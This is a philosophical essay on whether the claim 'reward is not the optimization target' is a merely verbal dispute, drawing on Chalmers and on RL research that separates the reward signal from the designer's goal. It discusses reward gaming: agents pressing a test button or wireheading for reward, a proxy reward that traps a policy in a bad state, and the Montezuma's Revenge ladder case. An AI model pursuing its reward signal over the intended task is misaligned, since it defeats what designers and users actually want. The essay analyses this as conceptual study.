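The other term, "optimization target", is in the title, but Turner explains it only in an appendix, where he gives two meanings. On one meaning, it is whatever the policy actually pursues. On the other, it is "the quantity to be optimized" by that policy. The first describes a policy's aim, but the second could also describe a measure of success that designers have set and the policy ignores. vonnik was right to ask for a definition, but asked about the wrong word. vonnik was unsure what "optimization target" meant, misremembered it as "objective target", and guessed that the reward function defined it.

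The meaning of "reward optimizer" has also become less clear since 2022. Turner writes in the main text of his December 2025 essay that reward optimisation need not involve tampering, which is hard to reconcile with the stricter test in the essay's prediction.

### Barring the disputed words

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a way to find out how much of an argument is about words. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about the meaning of some term. In his opening example, taken from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. People who agree on where the man and the squirrel were at every moment have no more facts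 to find out about them.

One can test whether a dispute is merely verbal by forbidding the disputed term and looking for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary on which the parties still disagree. For vonnik and Turner, "the number R received at each step" replaces "reward", and statements about the measure of success, the training target and the aim replace "optimise", one at a time. "RL agent" must also be removed.

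| Sentence without the disputed words | vonnik | Turner | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People score solutions to the problem by the expected sum of R | Yes | Yes | Vanishes |
| The updates tend to raise the expected sum of R | Yes | Yes, for policy gradients | Vanishes |
| R may fail to express what the designer wants | Yes | Yes | Vanishes |
| A system that does not pursue R does not pursue R | Yes | Yes | Vanishes |
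| After training, the policy would rather have R than the finished task | Apparently yes | Not in general | Stays |

vonnik and Turner agree about what the designer wants, even though vonnik calls the reward function the "objective function" and Turner denies that it expresses an objective. For the maze with dead ends an inch from the exit, vonnik suggests that the programmer make the rewards rise exponentially towards the exit and add a further reward for leaving. vonnik chooses these numbers for what they will teach the agent, as Turner thinks designers should, and neither of them believes that standing near the exit is nearly as good as getting out.

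If "RL agent" means a system that pursues R, vonnik's definitional claim becomes the tautology in the table. Chalmers suggests numbering a term's meanings in such cases. Turner's claim that RL agents₁ (the systems that RL algorithms have trained) do not in general pursue R can then be true alongside vonnik's claim that RL agents₂ (the systems that pursue R) always do.

It is less clear that vonnik and Turner disagree about the trained policy. By a rough test that Chalmers proposes, a leftover disagreement was part of the original one if settling it either way should bring reasonable parties to agree about the original sentence. If trained policies turned out to prefer R to the finished task, Turner would have to accept that reward is what RL agents optimise. If they didn't, vonnik could keep the sentence and say that these policies were never RL agents. So if vonnik holds strictly to the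 definition, the argument with Turner is verbal and no experiment is relevant to it. If vonnik would give up the sentence given that result, it was a prediction, and "by definition" did nothing to support it.

Chalmers stresses that the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive one between another. Turner and Gwern disagree about whether ordinary RL makes a language model prefer R to the finished task, and they could keep disagreeing in exactly those words. One forum commenter thought the whole problem would probably go away if everyone defined their terms better. That is true of most of the table, but it would be wrong to dismiss the entire debate this way. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a carefully conducted debate merely verbal takes on "a heavy burden of proof".

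Chalmers would say that once people agree on everything else, the question of which of the three senses is really optimising is about how a community uses a word. A survey of RL researchers could settle it. If they all sided with vonnik, Turner's title would go against the field's usage, but we would know no more about whether a robot will follow its reward from the counter to the light switch.

### Researchers who declared a change

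Other researchers, Barto himself among the earliest, have explicitly separated the roles that the textbook combines in reward. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto, distinguishes between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which an outside observer judges the agent. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), by Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis, applies a similar distinction to engineering. It argues that an agent with limited computing power may serve its designer's goal better if its own reward differs from that goal.

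Suppose the can-collecting robot plans only three steps ahead and the nearest can takes five steps to reach and bin. If it is rewarded only for cans, every plan it considers has a predicted total of 0, so setting off looks no better than staying put. With an extra 0.1 for each step towards a can, a plan that heads the right way has a predicted total of 0.3, and the robot collects more cans. The designer still measures success only by the number of cans collected. In this usage the agent maximises reward, but that measure of success has a different name.

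In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues separated a task from the reward function meant to express it. A task can be a set of acceptable policies. Suppose the robot alternates between two rooms that it can tell apart, and people want it to keep always to the left or always to the right, so that they know where to walk. If a reward function made both of these policies optimal, left and right would both be optimal in each room. Then keeping left in one room and right in the other would be optimal too, and people would collide with the robot. So no reward function of the usual kind, which depends only on states and actions, makes only the two acceptable policies optimal. Abel and colleagues could ask whether a reward function expresses a task because they defined the task separately. The question would have made no sense if "task" had meant "whatever the reward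 function rewards".

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Xiuyuan Lu, Benjamin Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) changed where reward comes from. The environment sends only observations, and a reward function computes the reward from the history of actions and observations. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses a similar set-up, in which the agent has to build its own state from its past actions and observations. Van Roy adds that people may keep track of the situation differently from the agent and attach rewards to their version of it.

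In the textbook's terms, a press of the test button that makes the counter send a 10 has a reward of 10. If reward depends on the history, the counter's 10 is only an observation, and the designer can write a rule that gives it a reward of 0 whenever it follows a press. The change also affects the convergence theorem for Q-learning with a table, which requires the agent to keep returning to every state. A complete history never occurs twice, so the guarantee does not carry over unless the agent can summarise its history in a limited number of states without losing relevant information.

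De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, makes the most radical change. He asks what reward could correspond to in people and finds two conflicting demands. It has to be simple enough to be an innate signal that drives learning, but it also has to be what a person is trying to achieve. He therefore gives the two roles to different quantities. The mind optimises a hidden quantity, "basic value", and the innate signal is evidence of it, much as the pattern of light on the retina is evidence of an object's distance.

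He warns that this is not "value" in the RL sense of expected future reward. He presents the standard problem as a special case in which the signal and the target are the same number. He also says that, by a known result, TD learning with a table still converges to the correct values of the hidden quantity as long as the signal is right on average at each step. Suppose the robot's counter misses one can in five, and the designer makes it send 1.25 for each can it registers. The average per can is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so the robot learns as though every can had sent a 1. But if pressing the test button has no basic value and sends a 10, the signal is systematically wrong and convergence to the correct values is no longer guaranteed. De Font-Reaulx's own example of failure is a signal that tracks sugar when the target is healthy eating.

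He says that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, because it would treat a signal it had manufactured as misleading evidence. This is plausible for an agent that can tell where its signal came from. But a simple TD learner updates on each reward of 10 in the same way, whatever produced it.

### When readers mix up the two quantities

Van Roy shows that confusing one quantity with another can do serious harm. He calls what people want for its own sake "true" reward and the number the agent works from "proxy" reward, and he gives each its own symbol. People choosing a proxy often assign reward to a state because it leads to something good, which he describes as confusing the state's reward with its value.

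In his example, an agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a true reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large true reward, and goes back to waiting. If the goal's reward is 100 and the average wait is 100 steps, a full circuit lasts 102 steps and averages a true reward of 99/102, or about 0.97 per step. If someone then gives the intermediate state a proxy reward of 5 because it is on the way to the goal, the circuit averages a proxy reward of 105/102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state averages 5. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

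Van Roy describes a similar result in an experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017). They had people compare short clips of play from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and trained an agent on a reward function fitted to those choices. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped. According to Van Roy, people preferred clips that brought the player closer to the key, and the algorithm treated their preference as a report of reward already earned.

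### The duties

These cases suggest what an author owes the reader when using "reward", or a word that goes with it, in a new way:

- State the new meaning where the word first appears. Turner did this for "reward optimizer" and should have done it for "optimization target".
- Set the new meaning beside the old one. De Font-Reaulx puts the standard problem and his own in adjacent columns, so that readers can see which quantity has moved.
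- Describe a case in which the two meanings give different answers. The test button does this for reward computed from the history. For an agent's aim, Turner's choice between pizza and reward does it well.
- Say which theorems carry over. Turner left R and the return as they were, so every theorem about return still holds. He could have said so, and added that these theorems do not describe what a policy will choose when reward and task come apart.
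- Leave quoted authors their own meaning. The agent in the survey that Turner quotes has the job of finding a policy, which makes it a learner, so the sentence is poor evidence of what anyone believed about the aims of trained policies.
- Choose a new word when the role changes. "Fitness", "basic value" and "proxy reward" all remind readers that something differs from the textbook. An author who calls the TD error "reward" would confuse people even after defining it.

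Turner's sentence, that reward is not in general "that-which-is-optimized by RL agents", could have met these duties as follows:

> I use "reward" as Sutton and Barto do, for the number the agent receives at each step. We score agents by the expected sum of these numbers, and policy gradient updates tend to raise it. But when I say that a trained policy optimises reward, I mean that it reliably prefers getting the reward to finishing the task when it can't do both. I predict that ordinary RL training will not usually produce such policies.

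This version is much longer than the original and would make a dull title. The forum reply that attributed the maximising to capabilities researchers similarly restated Turner's thesis as the claim that running a trained policy does not necessarily give a system that acts to maximise the reward function, and remarked that this was more obvious and somewhat less interesting. But the longer version contains a prediction, which an experiment could refute, that is hard to see in the original.

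### The same demand on arguments from the definition

vonnik owes readers an explanation too, because "RL agent" did as much work in that comment as "reward". If vonnik was reporting usage, the report has to fit the way researchers talk, and they apply the term to untrained and failing systems. If vonnik was stipulating a meaning, another rule applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a stipulation should not let anyone establish essentially new claims, for instance about the moon. An engineer who does not know whether a robot will go on pressing a disconnected button cannot find out by deciding to call it an RL agent.

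Ring and Orseau kept to this rule, and *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* broke it. vonnik could have kept to it by writing:

> An RL problem scores behaviour by the reward it brings, and RL algorithms change behaviour to raise that score. I call any system trained by such an algorithm an RL agent. I also expect these systems to pursue reward after training, and I would change my mind if they regularly chose to finish the task for no reward.

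Turner could accept all of this except the expectation.
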